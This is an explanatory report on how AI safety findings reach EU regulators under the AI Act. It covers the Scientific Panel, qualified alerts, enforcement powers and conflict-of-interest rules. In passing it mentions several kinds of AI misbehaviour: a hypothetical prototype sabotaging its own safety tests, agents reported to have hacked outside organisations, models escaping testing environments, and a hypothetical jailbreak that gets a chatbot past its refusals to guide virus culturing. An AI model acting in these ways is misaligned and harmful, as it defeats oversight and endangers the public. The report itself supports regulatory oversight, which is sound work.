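# How AI safety research reaches EU regulators: the Scientific Panel, the Advisory Forum and other channels

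## The EU's AI rules and the bodies that apply them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in all 27 member states and covers companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the Act, and national authorities enforce the rest. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 members have advised them since June 2026. AI safety researchers can put findings before regulators through both bodies, although neither can write rules or fine companies. There are also other routes, and which one suits a given finding depends on what the Act covers, who enforces the relevant part, and which legal text the finding would change.

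### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product in use, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and its provider's duties increase with the risk of the use. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns general-purpose models.

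Because "a wide range of tasks" is vague, the Commission has set a computation threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may not count as general-purpose if it lacks generality, and a versatile model below it may still qualify.

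Some of these models also carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them once its training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as one, either on its own initiative or after the Scientific Panel sends a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert. The provider, the company or person that develops a model and places it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It may argue in the same notification that its model should not be classified this way.

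Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers can escape some of this, but not if their model carries systemic risk. Systemic risk brings four further duties, which the European Commission summarises as follows:

- The provider evaluates the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
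- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay.
- It protects the model and the hardware it runs on against theft, misuse and the consequences of malfunction.

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the harms the Commission named when enforcement began: cyberattacks, disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and loss of control. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The four duties don't specify which test is state of the art for any of these harms, or how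 much mitigation is enough. Someone has to decide both, and this need gives safety research much of its opportunity to contribute.

### Who does what

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective steps and impose fines. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. An office of that size probably cannot evaluate many frontier models without help, so it needs the outside evidence that the law allows it to obtain.

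National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They check products already on the market, and they too can demand documents and impose fines. Many governments were slow to set up this supervision. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list. The AI Board, with one representative per member state, coordinates how the Act is applied across the Union. Its role is advisory, but the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion on some matters, including whether a code of practice is adequate.

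The two expert bodies sit beside this structure and have different jobs.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 experts | 174 members |
| Legal basis | Article 68 | Article 67 |
| Whom it advises | The AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities at their request | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Subject matter | General-purpose models and systems, systemic risk, model classification, evaluation methods, cross-border market surveillance | The whole Act, including standards and problems of implementation |

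Members of the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum serve two-year terms. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission described the Forum as a mix of academia, civil society and industry, with a permanent role for bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI providers.

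### The timetable, the fines and the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling of 7% or €35 million often quoted in press reports applies to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation. The Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses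 access for an evaluation. The penalty for refusing access is important for research because it gives the Commission's evaluators leverage that independent testers lack.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

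Days before those powers began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule. They also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but the ban's conditions exempt providers with adequate safeguards.

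The Omnibus left the core duties of model providers unchanged but widened the AI Office's remit. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the relevant articles. Under them, the office now supervises AI systems whose provider, or a sister company, also makes the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For all of these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The law also entitles the office to "adequate resources", but its funding still depends on the yearly budget.

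### Where a finding can enter the rules

The Act itself is the hardest text to change. The Commission proposes amendments, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, negotiate and adopt them. The original Act took from 2021 to 2024. The Omnibus took under eight months, from 19 November 2025 to its signature on 8 July 2026, according to Mondaq's chronology. It moved that fast because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August, so a researcher with a new result can't count on another amendment passing as quickly.

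The Commission can amend or supplement specified parts of the Act through delegated acts. It drafts them after consulting experts, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to use delegated acts to update the compute threshold, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when technology has moved on, so a measurement can become law without the Act going back through the full legislative process.

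Implementing acts deal with procedure. The Commission also drafts these, and a committee of member-state representatives gives an opinion on them. A recent one, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets binding rules for how the Commission gets access to a model it wants to evaluate and for keeping the test trustworthy. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

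Harmonised standards are detailed technical specifications that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Researchers need a seat on the committees that draft them, and the process is slow. A company that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The standards for high-risk systems were late, which delayed the Act.

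Guidelines, which explain how the Commission interprets the law, are faster to produce. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It also took comments from member states through the AI Board and drew on a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre. It published the guidelines on 18 July, less than three months after the consultation opened.

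Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties, including those on safety and security. They submitted it on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate. The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals of the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. In practice, however, a provider that does not follow the Code has to justify another way of complying, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta did not.

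The Commission can make an enforcement decision without a new rule. It decides alone, and each decision concerns one provider and rests on the evidence in one file. Before it can fine a company, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, if the Commission makes a prima facie finding of infringement, it can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Evidence about one model could therefore have consequences quickly. It would also face hostile scrutiny from the company's outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally see the documents in the Commission's file, except internal and certain confidential papers.

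### Policy-ready research

Each of these texts has its own drafters and closing date, and a true and important result can still fail to influence any of them. Research is policy-ready when it answers a question a regulator has the power to act on, provides evidence others can check, and arrives in time for the decision.

Such research could have informed the 2025 guidelines. The Commission had to decide when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it further on new data) becomes a provider itself. It decided that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. While the Commission was still choosing that threshold, a team could have measured on open models how dangerous capabilities change as the share of compute rises. It could have submitted the results before the consultation closed on 22 May 2025, with code and data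 so that other laboratories could rerun the experiment. The same study submitted in August would have had to wait for the guidelines to be revised.

Suppose a laboratory shows just as rigorously that a prototype it never released sabotages its own safety tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The AI Office may therefore have no duty to enforce against the developer, and the finding is not policy-ready unless someone reproduces it in a model on the market. The scope of this exclusion is disputed. The Commission already treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic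 over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape their testing environment.

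## Who sits on the Scientific Panel and how they were chosen

The Commission opened applications for the Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025, closed them on 14 September and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. It selected them under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which national governments had to approve. The regulation determines which researchers can advise the AI Office as panel members and when a tie to an AI developer disqualifies them.

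### What the call asked for

Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience with proven scientific impact, and independence from every AI provider. Each had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do and tend to do, for example with benchmarks, adversarial testing or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task
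- risk assessment, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use)
- mitigations, such as safety fine-tuning, filters, watermarks and companies' risk-management policies
- misuse and deployment risks, from biological weapons to manipulation, discrimination and loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- developers' own security, including the theft of model weights
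- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors
- measuring training compute and verifying companies' claims about it

Much of this list consists of standard topics in technical AI safety. For example, someone who had studied only deception in language models could apply under emergent risks without a background in law or policy.

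Applicants sent a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. Hundreds applied, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the Act.

### Terms, pay and vacancies

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They get no salary, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, whether they lead the task as rapporteur or contribute to it. It also reimburses their travel. Members can start work themselves, including a qualified alert about a model, but the regulation provides no pay for it. This arrangement favours people whose employers let them do panel work in office hours. It also gives the AI Office some influence over how the panel spends its time.

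Qualified applicants who were not selected went on a reserve list, which is valid until the term ends. If a member resigns or is dismissed, the Commission takes a replacement from that list and opens a new call only where necessary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for a new call each time. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that a reserve list would shut out people who had been busy during the first call or had gained relevant experience since. That complaint is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly. A researcher who did not apply in 2025 will probably have to wait for the next term, in mid-2028, and may then be competing with members who want to stay.

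### The nationality rules

Zenner reports that national governments used their say over the implementing regulation to press for nationality quotas. The regulation provides for one to three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission can depart from this if no qualified person applies from a country, or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. EEA nationals must also make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members.

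The European Commission publishes the members' names with their nationalities, so anyone can check the result:

| | Rule | Members appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At most 60 | 60 |
| EU and EEA nationals | At least 48 | 49 |
| Other nationals | At most 12 | 11 |
| Nationals of each EU or EEA country | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3, but none from Liechtenstein |

Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each, the maximum. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Zenner counts Switzerland towards the four-fifths requirement, but under the regulation it doesn't count because it is outside the EEA. The panel meets the requirement with or without Switzerland.

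The quotas are based on experts' nationality rather than where they work. Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi hold two of the 11 outside seats, as nationals of Ukraine and Egypt, but both work in Tübingen in Germany. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, as Key4biz's *Nascono lo Scientific Panel e il Forum consultivo* points out. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. So the quotas do little to spread seats among the EU's own research centres.

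Critics expected the quotas to weaken the panel's expertise. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) warned that a cap of three experts per country ignores that scarce skills may exist only in certain regions. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for frontier AI, and urged the Commission to use its exception. The Commission appointed one person from each. The Future of Life Institute defended the quotas, arguing that they stop a few countries from dominating and still leave room for experts from elsewhere. Some of the outside seats went to prominent specialists. It is impossible to tell whether the national seats displaced stronger candidates without the names of those who were not chosen, and the regulation requires the Commission to publish only the names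 of those it appointed.

### Who got the seats

According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel (ELLIS, 2026). Three members are from the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two others used to work there. The members chose one of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends both by simple majority and the Commission appoints them.

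The best-known member is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Several others are technical safety researchers:

- Sahar Abdelnabi helped to identify indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for a model to read.
- Maksym Andriushchenko develops attacks that get past models' safety training.
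- Mantas Mazeika, whose appointment CAIS (2026), the Center for AI Safety, announced, led work on a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests.
- Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden aims.
- Hjalmar Wijk led a study at METR, an evaluation organisation that now also has a contract with the Commission, comparing AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research.
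- Adam Gleave co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI and helped to show that simple adversarial strategies can beat superhuman Go programs.

Zenner had asked for this kind of member. He wrote that the EU's earlier expert groups had relied on generalists who did not work closely with the technology, and that an effective panel needed people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that develop them.

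By contrast, the ACM committee had wanted more expertise in ethics, law and the behavioural sciences. The Commission included some of that expertise too. Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are legal scholars, Judith Simon is a philosopher and Jakub Growiec is an economist. Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's digital minister, and Halldóra Mogensen sat in Iceland's parliament.

The selection rules set quotas for nationality and favour the underrepresented gender between equally qualified candidates. They don't require a balance of opinion about which risks are most serious, and members' priorities differ. Quattrociocchi, who studies disinformation and polarisation, told Key4biz that a central problem is how to measure whether a system is reliable enough for a given task, and how much it costs to check its output. Hobbhahn, by contrast, works on models with hidden aims. The 60 members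 may not all give the same weight to a safety researcher's finding about deception.

### The independence rule

Article 10 of the implementing regulation defines independence from AI providers. During the term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". The sentence ends with the qualification "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

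That ending may limit the ban to contracts that could affect a member's judgement, or it may explain why the ban covers every contract with a provider, on the assumption that any of them could affect independence. The call supports the second, stricter reading, because it leaves out the qualification and rules out any contractual relationship from the application onwards. But the regulation is the binding text, and the stricter reading has absurd results. For example, it would bar members from paying for a chatbot subscription, because that is a contract with a provider. The first reading is therefore more workable, although it leaves the Commission to decide case by case which contracts matter.

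Past jobs are no bar under either reading. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both worked at OpenAI before they joined the panel.

Evaluators who test models for developers are a harder case. Apollo Research and METR have both tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Article 10 bans contracts between the provider and "the expert". Read literally, the ban does not apply to a panel member whose organisation, rather than the member, signed the agreement with the developer, even if the developer's fees pay part of the member's salary. But if the member personally signs a confidentiality agreement to get access to the model, that is a contract with a provider, and on the strict reading it disqualifies them. On the narrower reading, it depends on the terms. A promise to keep model weights secure is probably harmless, but a clause that lets the developer veto publication could well affect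 independence.

Members must also declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising, including the interests of close relatives. The form covers support over the past five years to both the applicant and their research organisation. This includes non-monetary support, so applicants would normally need to list free model access or computing credits from a developer. The Commission publishes the declarations alongside the members' biographies, although it told applicants that it would ask search engines not to list them.

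A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If Commission officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or restrict the member's role, for instance by excluding them from drafting an opinion or voting. An evaluator with ties to OpenAI might therefore have to stay out of an alert about an OpenAI model but could still advise on how to measure training compute. The Commission also has to consider conflicts each time it assigns a task.

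The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had wanted a stricter system. It argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them. It also argued that AI providers could challenge decisions based on the panel's work by disputing the experts' impartiality, as a drug company had recently done successfully at the EU's Court of Justice.

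The Commission's first draft, as quoted in ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and made the absence of conflicts a selection criterion. ICCL asked the Commission to go further and disqualify anyone who declared a conflict. The final text contains neither the bar nor the criterion. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, noted that the conflict-of-interest rules had changed significantly when the Commission adopted the text. As a result, Article 10 does not expressly prohibit members from holding shares in an AI company, though they have to declare substantial holdings.

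Zenner argued for tolerating industry ties among some members, since the best people in the field often have research grants from industry or contracts to test its models. He said this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That argument works for decisions the whole panel votes on, such as qualified alerts, but it is weaker for individual tasks. A rapporteur and two contributors normally handle these, so one member with a conflict of interest is a third of the team.

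ICCL expected the Commission to find enough unconflicted academics easily, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that industry had captured much of academia. A total ban on ties would also have excluded many of the few people who have tested frontier models before release. Restrictions on particular tasks are the better compromise, provided that the Commission enforces them. ICCL's legal warning still applies, because a company facing a fine has every reason to read the declarations of the experts whose advice the Commission relied on.

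### The missing year

From August 2025, model providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce for another year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the meantime. The Commission believed that the AI Office could act on an alert even with few formal powers, and this prospect was meant to encourage companies to adopt the Code of Practice.

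The plan was optimistic, since applications were open until mid-September. The Commission then took eight and a half months to appoint anyone. By 1 June 2026, ten of the twelve months had passed without a panel that could issue an alert. The Advisory Forum was also late. In April, civil society groups complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the AI Office had not given them enough information about its timetable, despite several requests.

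For most of the year, then, the AI Office had to monitor the models without the panel's help. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control that day.

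## What the Scientific Panel can do: alerts, information requests and advice

Most of the Scientific Panel's work is advice, which the AI Office is free to ignore. The panel also has two stronger powers. It can send the office a qualified alert about a model, which the office must assess by a deadline, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. In both cases Commission officials decide what follows, and the panel cannot order an AI company to do anything.

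### The panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces, gives the panel these tasks:

- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks from general-purpose models
- helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks
- advising on which models count as general-purpose and which carry systemic risk
- helping to develop other tools and templates
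- supporting national market surveillance authorities, at their request and in cross-border work
- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, which settles disputes over a measure that one country has taken against an AI system

For each task, the Commission can appoint the rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair and the members concerned. Members can also volunteer. During the consultation on the draft rules, the European actuaries' association (AAE, 2024) asked whether the panel could issue opinions without a review by the AI Office. The final rules do not provide for such a review, and Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

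Implementing Regulation 2025/454, with which the European Commission set up the panel, has separate procedures for the more formal steps:

| Procedure | What it takes to start | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Three members ask the chair | The chair, who may then ask the Secretariat to organise it | None |
| Support for a national authority | A reasoned request from the authority | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request |
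| Request for provider information | A rapporteur, with the consent of 20 of the 60 members | The AI Office and the Commission | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Qualified alert | The votes of 31 of the 60 members | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert |

### Advice, national support, evaluations and hearings

Advice on classification matters most when a provider disputes its model's status. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments against systemic-risk status if they lack sufficient support. The panel can advise on whether the provider's evidence is sufficient. Its advice on evaluation methods could have a wider effect, because the AI Office can use a good test on every model it examines. Someone who has built a better benchmark should therefore probably offer it to the rapporteur of an evaluation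 task rather than wait for an alert about one model.

A national authority that wants the panel's help must explain what the help is for and why it is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the need to give all member states access to experts, and must give reasons if it refuses. This procedure suits findings about products. For example, a researcher who found a flaw in a recruitment tool would take it to the national authority, which could then ask the panel to help check it.

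*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also lets the Commission appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 let it appoint members directly, but it must select other experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. Before appointing anyone, the Commission looks at the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and at any owners, managers, staff or resources shared with one. The provider can object to the choice. If an evaluation could affect a member's impartiality in a task for the panel, the Commission gives that task to another member.

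The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence from outsiders for any of its tasks, including alerts. At least three members must request a hearing, and the chair does not have to grant it. The Secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the agenda and minutes published within two weeks, but the Commission did not adopt this proposal. Hearings are the only procedure that gives outside researchers a formal place in the panel's work, but they are poorly suited to sharing dangerous details.

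### The qualified alert

Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, so the panel does not have to prove the danger. But the Act does not define "concrete identifiable risk". The phrase probably rules out both general worries about a type of model and harm that would stay local.

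The choice of ground affects what the Commission can do next. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model already has systemic-risk status. It can evaluate other models only to check compliance, and only when the provider's documents are insufficient. A dangerous model without that status may therefore need to be designated before the Commission can investigate its systemic risks. The only alerts that Article 52 mentions as a basis for designation are those about a concrete risk. This is odd, because the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, describes alerts as a way to find models that should possibly have systemic-risk status. The gap probably makes little difference, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a panel with evidence for both grounds would do well to cite both.

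In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) made the kind of argument that such an alert would need. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They also noted that Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Yet they concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 currently. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic-risk status, and the Commission's guidelines tie generality to human language, which ESM3 neither reads nor writes. An alert about ESM3 would probably fail for the same reason, unless the Commission took a broader view of generality.

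The evidence would also need work. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings of the seven steps subjective, and they ran no experiment to see whether ESM3 helps anyone complete a step. They also say that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on 771 billion tokens (the small units into which a model divides its data) using 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10^21, which is well below the 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models. Their figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and the company's lawyers would quickly find the mistake.

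An alert must contain a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, not of the votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The rules of procedure might reduce that effect, because they have to cover voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects in time.

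The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, where it can later correct, change or withdraw the alert. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. At any time before it decides, the office can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit how often the office can do this.

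If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert. Otherwise, it must inform the AI Board before acting. The Secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures, so the panel keeps some influence over the case.

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can first talk to the provider in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The office must consult the AI Board before it starts an evaluation of the model.

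*Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and the article does not require an evaluation first. If a provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

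An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as a systemic-risk model, which brings extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

### Asking for a provider's data

The panel cannot demand documents from a company. Only the Commission can, and the panel's request to it has to pass several checks.

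The request must come from a rapporteur, whom the Commission appoints. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have a rapporteur, and the Commission would then have to appoint one before they could ask for data. At least a third of the panel must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires. A request for the results of a company's biological tests on one version of its model might pass, but a request for everything the company knows about the model would fail.

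The AI Office then assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it has to tell the panel why. If it agrees, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but does not have to, so the company might not receive a demand. The office regularly reports to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions.

When the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors can see them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep them safe. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

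This causes a problem when the panel votes on an alert, because with one rapporteur and two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who have not seen the provider's documents. Those members have to rely on what their three colleagues can tell them without disclosing confidential material.

### One finding from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher finds that a chatbot model on the EU market can guide people with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. The model normally refuses, but a short prompt gets past the refusals. The researcher has tested this safely, with volunteers growing a harmless virus that requires similar skills. Training the model used more than 10^25 operations, so the law already presumes that it carries systemic risk.

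None of the AI Office's reporting tools fits this case. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and a third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, which can investigate on its own initiative, but the office would have no deadline for deciding what to do unless the panel issued an alert. Outsiders have no right to trigger an alert, so the researcher has to persuade a panel member.

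The Commission publishes the names and biographies of the Scientific Panel's members, so a researcher can look for a specialist. Cassidy Nelson, for example, helped to develop the model of a biological attack that Qureshi and colleagues used. But members only have to answer the chair and the Secretariat, so an email may go unanswered and the finding may go no further. A good first message would take up no more than two pages, name the exact version of the AI model, give the dates of the tests, summarise the results and explain why the harm could spread across the EU. It would leave out the prompt and the laboratory protocol, which the researcher can share securely once a member is interested.

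Security researchers normally warn a company before they publish a flaw. The law does not require this here, but it may be the quickest way to reduce the danger. However, the company may then block the prompt, which would prevent the panel from reproducing the result. The researcher should therefore save complete records and, if possible, have another laboratory repeat the test before contacting the company. After the fix, the researcher should check whether other prompts still work, because the company may have blocked only one prompt and left the capability easy to access.

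The member will probably consult specialist colleagues, who will look for other explanations. Most importantly, they will ask whether the volunteers would have done just as well with a search engine. To answer that, the researcher needs a control group with internet access but no model. The colleagues will also ask whether older or freely downloadable models give the same help, because restricting one model would then achieve less. If the study has no control group or only a handful of volunteers, they may reasonably ask for a better study before going further.

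Three members could ask for a hearing. A hearing would be useful if the dispute were about method, such as how to measure how much a model helps novices. For this finding, it would draw attention to the weakness before anyone had fixed it.

**Deciding whether to ask for data.** Members may want to know whether the company's own tests showed the same problem, or how many users have asked for such help. They could try to get this data from the company, but they would have to find 20 supporters and wait for the AI Office. They do not need it here, because the researcher's experiment already gives them reason to suspect a concrete risk, and the office can demand the data from the company after the alert.

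**Getting 31 votes.** Most of the panel's members are not biologists. They need a short, plain account of what the volunteers managed to do and how sure the researcher is, and access to the full record if they want to check it. Some members may accept the result but doubt that it is a risk to the whole Union. The member who leads the alert should address that doubt in the text, for example by showing that anyone in the EU can use the model and that an outbreak would cross borders.

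During its review, the AI Office could ask for the raw transcripts, the model's settings or the volunteers' results. Each request pauses the review period, so the researcher should have all of this ready in one package, along with the analysis code. The office might then close the alert because the company has already fixed the problem, or it might test the model with far deeper access than the researcher had. If that evaluation confirms the finding, the Commission can request mitigation measures, or the company can offer stronger safeguards as binding commitments.

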